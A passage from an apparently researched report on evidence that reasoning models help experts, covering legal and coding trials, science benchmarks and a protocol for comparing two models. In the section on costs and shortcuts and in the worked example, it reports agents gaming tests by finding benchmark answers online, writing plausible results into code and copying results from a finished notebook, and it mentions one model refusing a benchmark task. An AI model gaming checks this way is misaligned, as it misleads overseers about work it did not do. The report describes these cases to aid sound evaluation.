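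This is probably because Schwarcz and colleagues averaged the students' individual ratios, so a few very fast students can raise the average a lot. Suppose two students without AI each earn a grade of 4 in 60 minutes, and two students with AI also earn a 4, one in 20 minutes and the other in 80. The average time falls by 17%, but the average ratio of grade to time rises by 88%. The separate figures for quality and time are a better guide to what a student gained.

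Hallucinations were rare in all three conditions. Each condition produced about 254 pieces of work, with 11 invented cases or facts in the work done with o1-preview, 3 with Vincent and 4 with no AI. If each hallucination were equally likely to occur with o1-preview or Vincent, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 3 would happen about 6% of the time. The same calculation for o1-preview and no AI gives 12%. A difference between the tools is still plausible, because Vincent could look up its sources.

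Of these trials, this one comes closest to comparing people using o1-preview with people using GPT-4o. o1-preview improved the quality of the legal analysis on three tasks, and its overall quality gains were larger than Vincent's. But Vincent is GPT-4o with a search tool and prompts added, and those additions could have helped or hindered its users. A fourth group using plain GPT-4o would have made the comparison much clearer.

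The students reported their own times. Schwarcz and colleagues registered the trial on 20 December 2024, more than six weeks after it ended, so the registration is not evidence that they chose their measures before seeing the results. They disclose that OpenAI and vLex gave the students free access to the tools but did not fund the study.

### The earlier trial with GPT-4

Schwarcz had already run a similar trial with GPT-4, reported in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024). In the summer of 2023, 59 Minnesota law students completed four tasks, two with GPT-4 and two without AI. The three researchers graded the work without knowing who had written it or whether they had used GPT-4. The table shows the effect of GPT-4 on each task.

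| Task | Grade (4-point scale) | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | +0.17 | −24.1% |
| Contract | +0.24 | −32.1% |
| Section of an employee handbook | +0.07 | −21.1% |
| Memo to a client | −0.07 | −11.8% |

GPT-4 saved time but barely improved the work. Schwarcz and colleagues say the quality gains in their later trial contrast markedly with this result. In *How AI Can Significantly Improve Legal Work* (Insurance Thought Leadership, 2026), Schwarcz describes "a clear break" from studies of earlier models. According to LawNext, the draft went further, concluding that reasoning models differ from models like GPT-4 in kind, not just in degree.

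The two trials can't support that conclusion. Within a single trial, students are assigned to tools at random and share the same tasks and grading scale, but the students, tasks and scale all differed between these two trials. Students in late 2024 may also have had more practice with AI. The registry entry describes a comparison with the GPT-4 trial as exploratory because the tasks were different.

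Contract drafting shows how misleading the comparison can be. In 2023, GPT-4 raised grades on this task more than on any other, but in 2024 neither newer tool improved quality on it. The 2024 contract, a non-disclosure agreement, may have left less room for improvement, which is a more likely explanation than o1-preview being worse than GPT-4 at helping students draft contracts.

Vincent, which ran on a chat model, also improved quality on four tasks, so something other than reasoning can produce such gains. Nor did o1-preview show any sign of saving more time than GPT-4 had. It reduced the time taken by 12–28% in the later trial, compared with 12–32% for GPT-4 in the earlier one.

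### How much faster developers felt

The best evidence on whether people can judge their own speed comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each on average. For each task, the researchers decided at random whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

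The developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards estimated that it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed. On a task that takes an hour without AI, an average developer would take about 71 minutes with it but believe it had taken 48.

The developers misjudged the effect of AI, but their forecasts of how long each task would take correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without). Screen recordings show that with AI they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting and checking output. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Some developers said that working with AI took less effort, which may be why it felt faster.

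The trial compared working with AI to working without it, and the developers could use whatever model they liked, so it did not test reasoning models against chat models. It is relevant to self-reports like those from Los Alamos, where many researchers thought they had worked at least twice as fast. If they had misjudged their time by the same proportion as METR's developers, they would have been only about a third faster. This error is much larger than the difference a scientist reports when saying that o1 saves 10% more time than GPT-4o.

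People can still be right about where AI helps. The law students in the GPT-4 trial expected the model to improve their speed more than the quality of their work, and they correctly identified the tasks on which it improved quality most.

The slowdown is less certain than the misjudgement. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 2% to 39%, so it would be significant at the usual threshold but not at 0.005. The developers also knew these large, mature projects very well, which left less for AI to add. METR (2025) considered "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a much more robust takeaway than the claim that AI slows developers down.

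### METR's later estimates

METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025. It included ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the original developers and 4% less for the new ones. Both intervals include no effect, running from 38% less time to 9% more for the original developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

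METR considers these results unreliable. More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Some also found it hard to report their time because they worked on something else while an agent was running.

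A trial can miss much of AI's benefit if developers hold back tasks that AI would speed up. Suppose AI halves the time on 40 of a developer's 100 equally long tasks and makes no difference to the rest. The true saving is 20%. If the developer withholds 20 of the tasks that AI speeds up, the trial will measure a saving of only 12.5%. METR therefore thinks that its new estimates are probably too low and that AI was speeding up developers by early 2026.

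This problem should be smaller in a trial that compares two models, because nobody has to work without AI.

Because a no-AI group is so hard to recruit, some researchers estimate the benefit from output instead. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated from this figure that coding agents had more than doubled the total output of the company's researchers. The calculation assumes that the new code is as good and concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with it. It also has no control group, so it is much weaker evidence than a trial.

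### Trials that assign different models

As of December 2026, no trial seems to have randomly assigned scientists to either a reasoning model or a chat model, or to different reasoning settings. Existing trials of scientific work were designed to answer other questions. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (2026) describes one such trial, in which 288 researchers worked in 103 teams.

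In one randomised trial, teams of researchers checked whether published social science results could be reproduced, working without AI, with ChatGPT as an assistant, or with ChatGPT leading the work. Teams that used ChatGPT as an assistant did better than teams it led, but no better than teams without AI. The trial varied how much of the work the AI did and did not compare different models.

A laboratory trial did give people access to reasoning models. In Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, one group of novices attempted laboratory tasks with ordinary internet resources alone, and another could also use mid-2025 models, including o3. Scientists who didn't know which group a person was in judged the results. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the other group completed the main set of tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the participants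 weren't scientists, and nobody was assigned a chat model for comparison.

The trial with the closest design used business tasks. Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, randomly assigned more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to one of 13 models or to no AI. The tasks, such as analysing the results of an experiment on customers, took about 26 minutes on average. Experienced professionals graded the work out of seven.

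Merali reports that each year of model progress cut the time per task by 8%. That figure doesn't cleanly compare newer models with older ones, because the calculation includes people who had no AI and treats them as if they had a model from November 2022. Among AI users alone, a tenfold increase in training compute was associated with a 6% saving in time, which could easily be chance (p = 0.31).

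On tasks that needed only analysis and writing, Merali also graded the quality of the models' own answers. Their scores rose by about half a point for each tenfold increase in training computation, and the best models averaged more than 6. People using the models averaged about 4.35 whether their model was weak or strong. The 95% interval for the trend among users, −0.33 to +0.27 points, excludes a gain as large as the models' own.

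Merali's explanation is that people's edits brought the best answers down towards their own level. They may also have given the model only part of the task, as many of Bean and colleagues' participants did. Merali compared models by release date and training computation, not by whether they were reasoning models. Scientists working in their own field might make better use of a strong model than these participants did.

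## Calculations with known answers and open-ended research judgement

A physicist can check a calculation by repeating it, but nobody can check in the same way whether a research proposal is worth pursuing. In tests published in 2026, the best models got nearly all of the calculations right but did little better than guessing when choosing between proposals.

### Fifty unpublished calculations

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 problems collected from specialists across theoretical physics. Without AI, a leading expert in the right area could typically solve one in about a day or less. Almost all the final answers are numbers, so they are easy to grade and very hard to guess, unlike the answers to GPQA Diamond's four-option questions.

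As far as the researchers knew, none of the answers was public when they ran the tests, so a model couldn't have memorised one in training or found it with a web search. Some contributors supplied results from their own notes, but more often they altered a problem from a recent paper so that the old answer no longer applied. One such problem is to calculate the Page time of a black string (a stretched-out black hole), a turning point in how its radiation carries away information. The calculation in the original paper is in five dimensions, and the new one is in four. One of the paper's authors needed about a day to adapt it. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 used the five-dimensional formulas and got the answer wrong.

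The protection isn't complete. Some contributors had used AI tools to solve their own problems, so Chandra and colleagues can't rule out that answers leaked. They have also published the problems, so later models could train on them.

The table shows how many of the 50 problems each agent solved, and its average cost per problem at list prices.

| | With web search | Without web search | Cost, with search |
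|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 | $2.33 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 | $4.81 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 | $1.90 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 | $0.75 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 | $6.23 |

Astra's score of 49 has a 95% confidence interval of about 89% to almost 100%. Its lead over Opus is less certain. With web search, Opus missed three problems that Astra solved and solved none that Astra missed, which gives p = 0.25 on a sign test. Each agent also had only one attempt.

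Searching the web made little difference, even though many of the problems depend on formulas from particular papers. Chandra and colleagues infer that the models have memorised much of the physics literature.

Progress on such problems has been fast. In February 2025, *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* tested models including GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini on 57 other problems, and the models failed to solve most of the research-level ones. But Chandra and colleagues call their own problems "turn-the-crank" research, in which someone has already chosen the question and the technique exists. They also report, from experience rather than measurement, that agents asked to propose new problems dwell on details that a physicist would find dull.

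### When the answer key is wrong

Astra's score was lower at first because the researchers had marked several more of its answers wrong. When they consulted the contributors, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. After the corrections, Astra's answer was right in each of these cases.

Uncorrected errors in an answer key limit how well any model can score. If four of the 50 answers had been wrong and nobody had noticed, a perfect agent would have scored 92%. The strongest agents lose the most points, because a weak agent would probably have failed those problems anyway. A faulty key can therefore hide part of a reasoning model's lead over a chat model.

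Rechecking only the answers that a model appears to get wrong introduces its own bias, because it can raise the model's score but never lower it. If the expert and the model made the same mistake, nobody rechecks the answer. Such shared mistakes should be rare when the answers are this hard to guess.

Chandra and colleagues thought their problems were harder on average than those in other physics collections, including CritPt, a set of unpublished problems by more than 50 physicists. Yet models have scored much lower on CritPt. The Decoder reported 9.1% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, and Hugging Face's *physics-intern*, a scaffold for physics research, later reached 31.4% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Inaccurate grading might explain part of the difference, as Chandra and colleagues suggest for some physics benchmarks, but the Gemini models are also older than Astra.

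### Short answers and research tasks in one benchmark

*FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI benchmark that includes both kinds of work. Former olympiad medallists and coaches wrote the 100 Olympiad questions, each with a number, an expression or a short phrase as its answer. Scientists who had PhDs or were studying for them wrote the 60 Research tasks, each of which should take such a scientist at least three to five hours. Each Research task has a 10-point marking scheme, and an answer with seven or more points counts as a success. GPT-5 grades both parts.

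GPT-5.2 scored 77% on Olympiad and 25% on Research. Open-endedness can't explain the whole gap, because the Research tasks are also longer and more specialised. A Research answer that earns six points counts as a failure, even if a scientist would have found it useful.

The marking schemes also make the Research tasks less open than they look. One chemistry task asks how chemists can modify the nitrogen atoms in a dye molecule and what happens when they do. The marking scheme awards a point for describing a particular thiolate-based reaction that the question doesn't name, so an answer that proposed another workable method would lose that point. OpenAI writes in *Evaluating AI’s ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025) that it would ideally have had human experts grade every response, but that this wouldn't scale.

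### Designing experiments

*TastyBench*, an earlier project on research judgement, distinguishes strategic taste, which is choosing what problem to work on, from tactical taste, which is choosing how to approach it. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured tactical taste on eight machine-learning tasks. The model being tested describes an experiment in words. A separate coding agent, the same one for every model and human expert, writes the code, runs it and reports the result. The model then proposes the next experiment, until it has used 40 hours on one graphics processor or five days have passed.

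Jaffe and Sherburn keep the tasks secret to prevent contamination, but they describe one they left out. The model must choose 500 million tokens of training text from a pool of about 5 billion in nine languages. The score depends on how well a small language model trained on that selection predicts new text.

Such a task has no correct answer, only a better or worse score. Jaffe and Sherburn compare how much processor time the expert and the model need to reach the same score. If the expert needs 40 hours and the model 20, the model's "compute multiplier" is 2. They recruited 24 experts, at least two per task, and used the best human attempt at each task as the baseline.

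Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It was probably more efficient than the best experts, but the size of its advantage is very uncertain because there were only eight tasks, one of which Opus refused. The multiplier doesn't count the tokens that a model writes while planning, which favours models that reason at length. But even with those tokens included, a run cost $282 for Opus, compared with $9,123 for the experts.

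The experts still did some things better. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the experts with the strongest runs first measured how much the score varied between identical experiments, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a result was due to luck.

None of the 540 model submissions they classified contained a structural component new to the literature. None of the experts' submissions did either, so the tasks may not need one.

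### Choosing between proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests something closer to strategic taste by showing a model two proposals for AI safety research and having it pick the one an experienced researcher preferred. A typical proposal sets out a problem, research questions and a series of experiments.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only the 92 pairs of proposals for which one researcher was strongly confident and had scored the two at least two points apart. They treated that researcher's preference as the correct answer.

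Claude Fable 5 matched the preferred choice 60% of the time, the best result among 19 models. The estimate for human experts is 77%, based on comparing the labels with scores by researchers who had not discussed the proposal with the person who set the label. Agreement was 83% where another researcher had scored both proposals, but there were only 50 such pairs.

With 92 pairs, the standard error of Fable 5's score is √(0.6 × 0.4/92), or 5.1 points, so its 95% interval runs from about 50% to 70%. That interval is too narrow, because the pairs reuse 50 proposals, some up to ten times. Fable 5 is also the best of 19 models, and if all 19 had guessed independently, the best would have got 55 or more of the 92 pairs right about half the time. The test therefore provides little evidence that any model can do this task better than chance. The evidence for a gap between Fable 5 and the experts is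 stronger, because that gap is about 2.5 standard errors.

The other 18 models all scored within two standard deviations of chance. The lowest scored about 41%, and a score is clearly worse than guessing only if the model gets 36 or fewer of the 92 pairs right (39%).

### Chat models and reasoning effort

The four tests differ in whether they can show that reasoning helps:

| | Chat models tested | Models tested at several effort levels |
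|---|---|---|
| Chandra and colleagues (TheoPhysEval) | None | None |
| Wang and colleagues (FrontierScience) | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2, o3 |
| Jaffe and Sherburn (TasteVal) | GPT-4, GPT-4o | Claude Opus 5.0 |
| Baig and colleagues (TASTE) | None | Five, including Claude Fable 5 |

TheoPhysEval has the most impressive scores but can't show how much reasoning contributed, since every agent ran at its highest effort.

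On FrontierScience, more reasoning raised GPT-5.2's score from 67.5% to 77.1% on Olympiad and from 18% to 25% on Research. The gain was larger on Olympiad in percentage points but larger on Research relative to the starting score. The odds of success rose by a factor of about 1.6 on Olympiad and 1.5 on Research, so these results don't show that reasoning helps less on open-ended tasks. o3 scored slightly lower on Research with high reasoning effort than with medium.

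In TasteVal, the chat model GPT-4 had a multiplier of 0.03 and o1 had 0.07. Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that multipliers doubled every 14 months before December 2025. The full o1 was released 18 months after GPT-4, so at that rate its multiplier should have been about 0.07, and o1 doesn't stand out from the general trend. GPT-4 also ran in a simpler scaffold, which makes the comparison less direct. Opus 5.0's multiplier rose as effort increased from low to medium to max. Forcing it to write even more between experiments raised the multiplier by another 38%, but the interval for that gain includes zero, and the runs cost 53% more.

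On TASTE, Fable 5 scored 48% at low effort and 60% at max effort when comparing two proposals, and 46% and 58% when rating each proposal separately. It was the only one of the five models to improve in both formats. This could be a real benefit of reasoning in a stronger model, or it could be chance, since five models were tested.

Extra effort can also be expensive. In *FrontierPhysics* (2026), which tests agents on physics research from start to finish, GPT-5.6 Sol cost an average of $2.79 per task at "xhigh" effort and $10.35 at "max".

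### Training or unreliable labels?

One explanation for the poor results on TASTE is that developers train models mainly on work that a program can check. A model may have had millions of graded attempts at mathematics but very few at choosing between research proposals. One participant in a forum discussion of *TASTE* was unsure how well research taste learned on checkable problems would carry over to problems that are hard to check.

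Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of their tasks, so the model had to work out for itself whether it was making progress. The multiplier of Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of Opus 4.5 from 0.14 to 0.057. Models seem to depend heavily on a clear score, though with four tasks neither drop is statistically significant. The experts never attempted this version, and their performance might have fallen just as much.

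The other explanation is that the labels are unreliable. Before discussion and filtering, researchers' preferences matched their colleagues' only 53% of the time, barely better than a coin flip. Discussion alone didn't improve agreement with researchers outside the discussion, which was 49% afterwards. Agreement reached 68% when only strongly confident judgements were counted, and 77% after the remaining filters.

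A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and each researcher independently picks it with probability q. Two researchers agree when both are right or both are wrong:

q² + (1 − q)² = 0.77

This gives q = 0.87, so a perfect judge would match the labels only 87% of the time. A model that matches them 60% of the time would pick the better proposal about 64% of the time. On these assumptions, unreliable labels reduce the measured gap between models and experts from 23 points to 17, so they can't explain why Fable 5 did worse than the experts.

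The same calculation gives q = 0.62 for the unfiltered preferences. Even a perfect judge would then score only 62%, so a test built on those labels could hardly have distinguished an expert from random guessing.

The calculation assumes that there is a better proposal to find, which is sometimes doubtful. In the recorded discussions, 17% of disagreements arose because someone had misread the proposal, which rereading can fix. But 21% came from weighing importance, novelty and feasibility differently, and another 23% from different expectations about how well a technique would work. An experiment might settle the disagreements about technique, but not those about how to weigh the criteria.

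Baig and colleagues also found that the models often focused on how well a proposal answered the question Opus 4.6 had been given when writing it, although the instructions said not to. Removing the question raised the models' accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. On the other 74 pairs, Fable 5 scored 69%. Unreliable labels would not produce this habit, but training that rewards models for answering the user's question could well do so.

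## How to design a test that could settle the claim

None of the studies described so far drew its tasks at random from a research group's actual requests. A group of five or six people could run such a test in a few weeks. The protocol below compares the model the group uses now (the old model) with a reasoning model it might switch to (the new model).

### The claim and what would refute it

The basic version tests claim 1, that the new product beats the old one, but only for this group's own work. To test claim 2, the group can compare one model with reasoning on and off, if the off setting really stops the reasoning. To test claim 3, it can give both models the same budget. The protocol can't test claim 4, because it scores what the models write, not what researchers achieve with them.

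The group should decide in advance what result would refute the claim. "No significant difference" is not enough, because a test with five tasks will almost never find one. A better rule starts from the smallest gain worth paying for, say 10 percentage points in the success rate:

- If the whole 95% confidence interval for the gain is above zero, the result supports the claim that the new model is better.
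- If the whole interval is below 10 points, the result refutes the claim of a worthwhile gain.
- If the interval includes both zero and 10 points, the test is inconclusive.

An interval from 2 to 8 points meets the first two conditions, so the new model would be better, but not by enough to matter. If the group writes down these rules and its planned analysis before running the models, it can't choose the analysis that gives the answer it hoped for.

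### Drawing tasks from a log

Most benchmarks don't sample tasks this way. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, at least 27% included tasks chosen because they were easy to obtain, and only 16% reported uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. Convenient tasks can mislead in ways that are hard to notice. For example, the AIME exam bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, and a good score doesn't show that a model can handle harder arithmetic.

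The group should collect every request its members sent to an AI tool over the past few months, remove duplicates and follow-up messages, and draw tasks at random from the rest. Tasks suggested from memory would favour the new model, because people tend to remember the ones the old model got wrong.

A log has its own bias, because it contains only what members thought worth asking. If they assumed the old model couldn't do a long derivation, they never asked for one, and the test won't measure any gain on such tasks. For a couple of weeks before the draw, members should also write down tasks they considered giving to a model but didn't.

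### Running the models

Both models need the same files, search engine, code tools and time limit. Otherwise the group may credit the new model with an improvement that came from a better search tool.

A group that has used the old model for a year has probably adapted its prompts to it, which could bias the test against the new model. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* points out that adapting an agent to a task can raise its performance, and that a pass rate alone doesn't show how much further performance could rise. The group should set aside about 20 practice tasks, spend the same number of hours tuning prompts for each model on them, and then leave the prompts unchanged.

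The test should run the two models in the same week, in random order, and record the exact versions. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace a model's weights without changing its name or telling users.

Each model should attempt each task three times, starting a new conversation each time. The experts grade the first answer for the main test, so nobody can pick the best of the three. The other two show how consistent the model is.

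The group can also use the extra answers to check the procedure, by comparing the old model's first answers with its second ones as if they came from two different models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a null test of this kind. If the second answers look much better than the first, something is wrong with the procedure, because the model has not changed.

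### Blind grading

For each task, someone who knows the subject writes a rubric before seeing any answers. The rubric should specify the result a good answer must reach and the errors that would make an answer unusable. A grader who writes the rubric afterwards may unintentionally reward whatever the more impressive answer contained.

A colleague then removes the models' names, puts the answers into one format and shuffles them. Two experts separately grade each answer as a pass or a fail, and a third settles disagreements. The group should report how often the first two agreed. Two people flipping coins would agree half the time, so a fairer measure for pass-or-fail grades is twice the agreement rate minus one, which is 0 for coin flips and 1 for perfect agreement. If the experts agree on only 60% of answers, the measure is 0.2, and the group needs to make the rubric clearer before adding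 more tasks.

Grading takes most of the time, so a group may want a language model to do it. Model graders have improved in some respects. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reports that the 2026 models it tested hardly favoured an answer for being first or second, but all five had a verbosity bias. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), most models preferred longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 preferred shorter ones. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that models also tended to give their own answers higher marks, so neither of the models being compared should be the grader. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that labels saying who wrote an answer can also bias model graders, so the names have to be hidden from them too.

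Adding more tasks won't correct a biased grader. Suppose both models fail half the tasks, and the grader wrongly passes 15% of the new model's failures, because those answers are longer, but only 5% of the old model's. The new model will appear 5 points better, and in a large enough test that difference will be statistically significant. A group that uses a model grader should first compare its marks with experts' marks on a sample of answers from each model separately. Average agreement could be high even if the grader is lenient to only one of the models.

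### Costs and shortcuts

The group should record the tokens, the price, the running time and the minutes people spent checking each answer. It should record tokens as well as dollars because price changes can soon make a comparison in dollars alone out of date. Kapoor and colleagues note that the price of o3 fell by 80% after its release.

Someone also has to read the transcripts, because a model can get the right answer without doing the work. In Kapoor and colleagues' web-research tests, agents found the benchmark's answers online eight times. On programming tasks, some agents wrote plausible results into the code to pass the tests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, found similar cases when it searched its agent logs. CAISI warns that spot checks may miss rare cheating and suggests using AI tools to search all the transcripts. People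 should then confirm what the tools find.

The group should decide beforehand what counts as a shortcut and apply the same rule to both models. It should also examine the failed tasks, because a failure caused by a missing file doesn't show that the model can't do the analysis. In three of Kapoor and colleagues' benchmarks, agents ran into a problem such as a crashed browser or a missing file in about 40% of failed tasks.

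### How many tasks

In a paired comparison, only disagreements, the tasks where one model succeeds and the other fails, help show which model is better. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) therefore treats the number of disagreements as the real sample size. The number of tasks a group needs depends on how often the models disagree and how unevenly the disagreements split between them.

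To derive it, we score each task +1 if only the new model succeeds, −1 if only the old one does, and 0 otherwise. The average score is the gain, d. If the models' results differ on a share s of the tasks, the squared scores are 1 on those tasks and 0 on the rest, so they average s. The variance of the scores is therefore s − d². If the models were equally good, d would be zero and the variance would be s.

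With n tasks, an observed gain is significant at the 5% level if it is larger than 1.96√(s/n). The observed gain varies around the true one with a standard error of √((s − d²)/n). For it to pass the threshold 80% of the time, the true gain has to be 0.84 of these standard errors above the threshold:

d = 1.96√(s/n) + 0.84√((s − d²)/n)

Solving for n gives

n = (1.96√s + 0.84√(s − d²))² / d²

Medical researchers use the same formula to plan comparisons of two screening tests, as in *Performance of Malnutrition Universal Screening Tool and Patient-Generated Subjective Global Assessment*.

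Suppose the new model alone succeeds on 25% of tasks and the old one alone on 10%. Then s = 0.35 and d = 0.15:

n = (1.160 + 0.481)² / 0.0225 ≈ 120

For a 5-point gain with disagreement on 25% of tasks, s = 0.25 and d = 0.05:

n = (0.980 + 0.418)² / 0.0025 ≈ 780

The second test needs over six times as many tasks, mainly because n depends on the square of the gain. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) uses a slightly simpler formula, which gives about 114 tasks for the first test and 777 for the second.

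Kotawala also warns that many sample-size calculators are designed for two separate groups, and that users commonly make the mistake of adjusting the result for pairing, which can give them half the number of tasks they need. For example, comparing success rates of 65% and 60% requires 1,028 tasks, but this shortcut gives 515. Pairing still reduces the number needed. For 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard, the paired test needed fewer than half as many questions as the unpaired one in the typical case.

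The number of tasks a group needs depends on how often its two models disagree, which it usually won't know in advance. To detect a 15-point gain, it needs about 70 tasks if the models disagree on 20% of them and about 170 if they disagree on 50%. *Blinded sample size review for McNemar's test* (Schepers, Brannath and colleagues, 2026) describes a solution from clinical trials. After the first 40 tasks, for example, a colleague counts the disagreements without telling anyone which model won them, and the group recalculates how many tasks it needs. This doesn't make a false positive more likely, whereas repeatedly checking which model is ahead and stopping when the result looks favorable would.

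The group analyses the result with the sign test, called McNemar's test when the outcomes are success or failure. The exact version is too conservative with small samples, so *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) recommends the "mid-p" version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the usual two-sided p-value. Across 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs, the mid-p version's false-positive rate never exceeded 5%. The free Python library *evalci* (2026) is designed for paired comparisons of language models.

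Refuting a gain can take more tasks than confirming one. If the models are equally good but disagree on 35% of tasks, a test with 120 tasks will rule out a 10-point gain less than half the time. For 80% power, the test needs ((1.96 + 0.84)√0.35 / 0.10)², or about 275 tasks. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) uses a similar formula with a 90% interval, which would lower the number here to about 216.

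### Why repeated runs don't replace more tasks

The measured gain is uncertain both because a model's answers vary and because the choice of tasks does. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls these prediction noise and data noise. With K answers per task from each model, the variance of the measured gain is

(variance between tasks + variance between answers / K) / n

Repeated runs reduce only the second term. In an example from Miller with 198 questions, collecting ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. On the same assumptions, unlimited answers per question would reduce it only to about 6.6. Asking 1,980 questions once each would require the same number of answers as asking 198 questions ten times, but would reduce the detectable difference to 4.2 points.

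The exception is a group that cares only about a fixed set of tasks, such as a report it produces every week. Its results don't need to generalise to other tasks, so repeated runs of the same tasks are enough.

### Related tasks and types of task

Ten requests from one project tell the group less than ten from different projects. If each project contributes m tasks and ρ measures how alike results are within a project (0 for unrelated, 1 for identical), then n tasks are worth about

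n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 120 tasks, three per project and ρ = 0.16, that is 120/1.32, or about 91.

The loss of precision can be much larger when many test problems come from a few sources. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested models on samples of 100 school mathematics problems. When the problems came from 100 different templates, the standard deviation of a model's score between samples was 2.7 points. When they were ten variants of each of ten templates, it was 9.2 points. On a programming benchmark, 40 tasks from two software projects gave about as precise a score as 26 tasks chosen at random.

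In a paired comparison, ρ has to describe the difference between the two models' scores on each task, because difficulty that affects both models equally cancels out. The group can allow for related tasks by resampling whole projects at random, as *Argo-Bench* does with scenarios, but this works only with many projects. When Qiu's tasks came from two projects, 95% intervals calculated this way contained the true score only 53% of the time.

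The group should also report results for each type of task separately. An average gain of 10 points could mean 10 points everywhere, or 30 points on derivations and nothing on the other two thirds of the work. But the samples for each type will be small. *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing models' fairness, runs significance tests only on the larger pooled sets for this reason. It reports intervals without tests for individual subject areas, and labels any group with fewer than 25 pairs as an insufficient sample.

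### Comparing the models at equal spending

If the new model costs six times as much per answer, a fair test of claim 3 gives the old one six attempts and a way to choose which answer to submit. If the old model succeeds on 40% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, at least one of the six will be right 1 − 0.6⁶ ≈ 95% of the time. But choosing one at random gives the right answer only 40% of the time.

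Choosing well requires a check. Suppose a program accepts every right answer and 20% of wrong ones, and the old model submits the first answer that the program accepts. That answer is right with probability

0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.77

More attempts can't raise this figure, because they don't make the check more accurate. On a harder task, where only 5% of attempts succeed, the figure is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2), or 0.21, so about four in five accepted answers are wrong.

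An equal-spending comparison is therefore most useful for work that a program can check quickly, such as code with good tests or an equation whose solution can be substituted back in. No quick check can show whether a literature search missed an important paper. A majority vote needs no check, but it fails when the model's most common answer is wrong. A researcher could read all six drafts and pick one, but the group then has to include the researcher's time in the cost.

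The group must also be able to use the check in everyday work. If the old model can use the graders' answer key to choose among its attempts, the result is a best-of-six score, which no user could obtain on a new problem.

### A worked example

A six-person biophysics group, for example, might want to know whether to switch to a reasoning model. Its log contains 410 separate requests from the past three months. The group draws 120 at random, from about 40 projects: 48 literature questions, 42 data analyses and 30 derivations. It sets 10 percentage points as the smallest gain worth paying for and plans for a gain of 15, with disagreement on 35% of tasks. After the first 40 tasks, a colleague reports 14 disagreements, which matches the planned 35%, so the group keeps the sample at 120.

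The two graders agree on 211 of the 240 first answers, or 88%, which gives an agreement measure of 0.76. The transcripts show that the new model twice copied results from a finished notebook left in the data folder, and the group counts both cases as failures under its rule on shortcuts. The group also compares the old model's first and second answers. Only the first answer succeeded on 13 tasks and only the second on 11, so a fifth of the results changed by chance, in roughly equal numbers each way.

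The table shows how many tasks had each outcome. The group adds 0.5 to each count before calculating the intervals, which is a simple correction for small samples.

| | Both succeed | Only new | Only old | Both fail | Gain in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literature | 20 | 9 | 7 | 12 | +4 (−12 to +20) |
| Data analysis | 16 | 11 | 3 | 12 | +19 (+2 to +35) |
| Derivation | 6 | 10 | 2 | 12 | +27 (+5 to +45) |
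| All | 42 | 30 | 12 | 36 | +15 (+5 to +25) |

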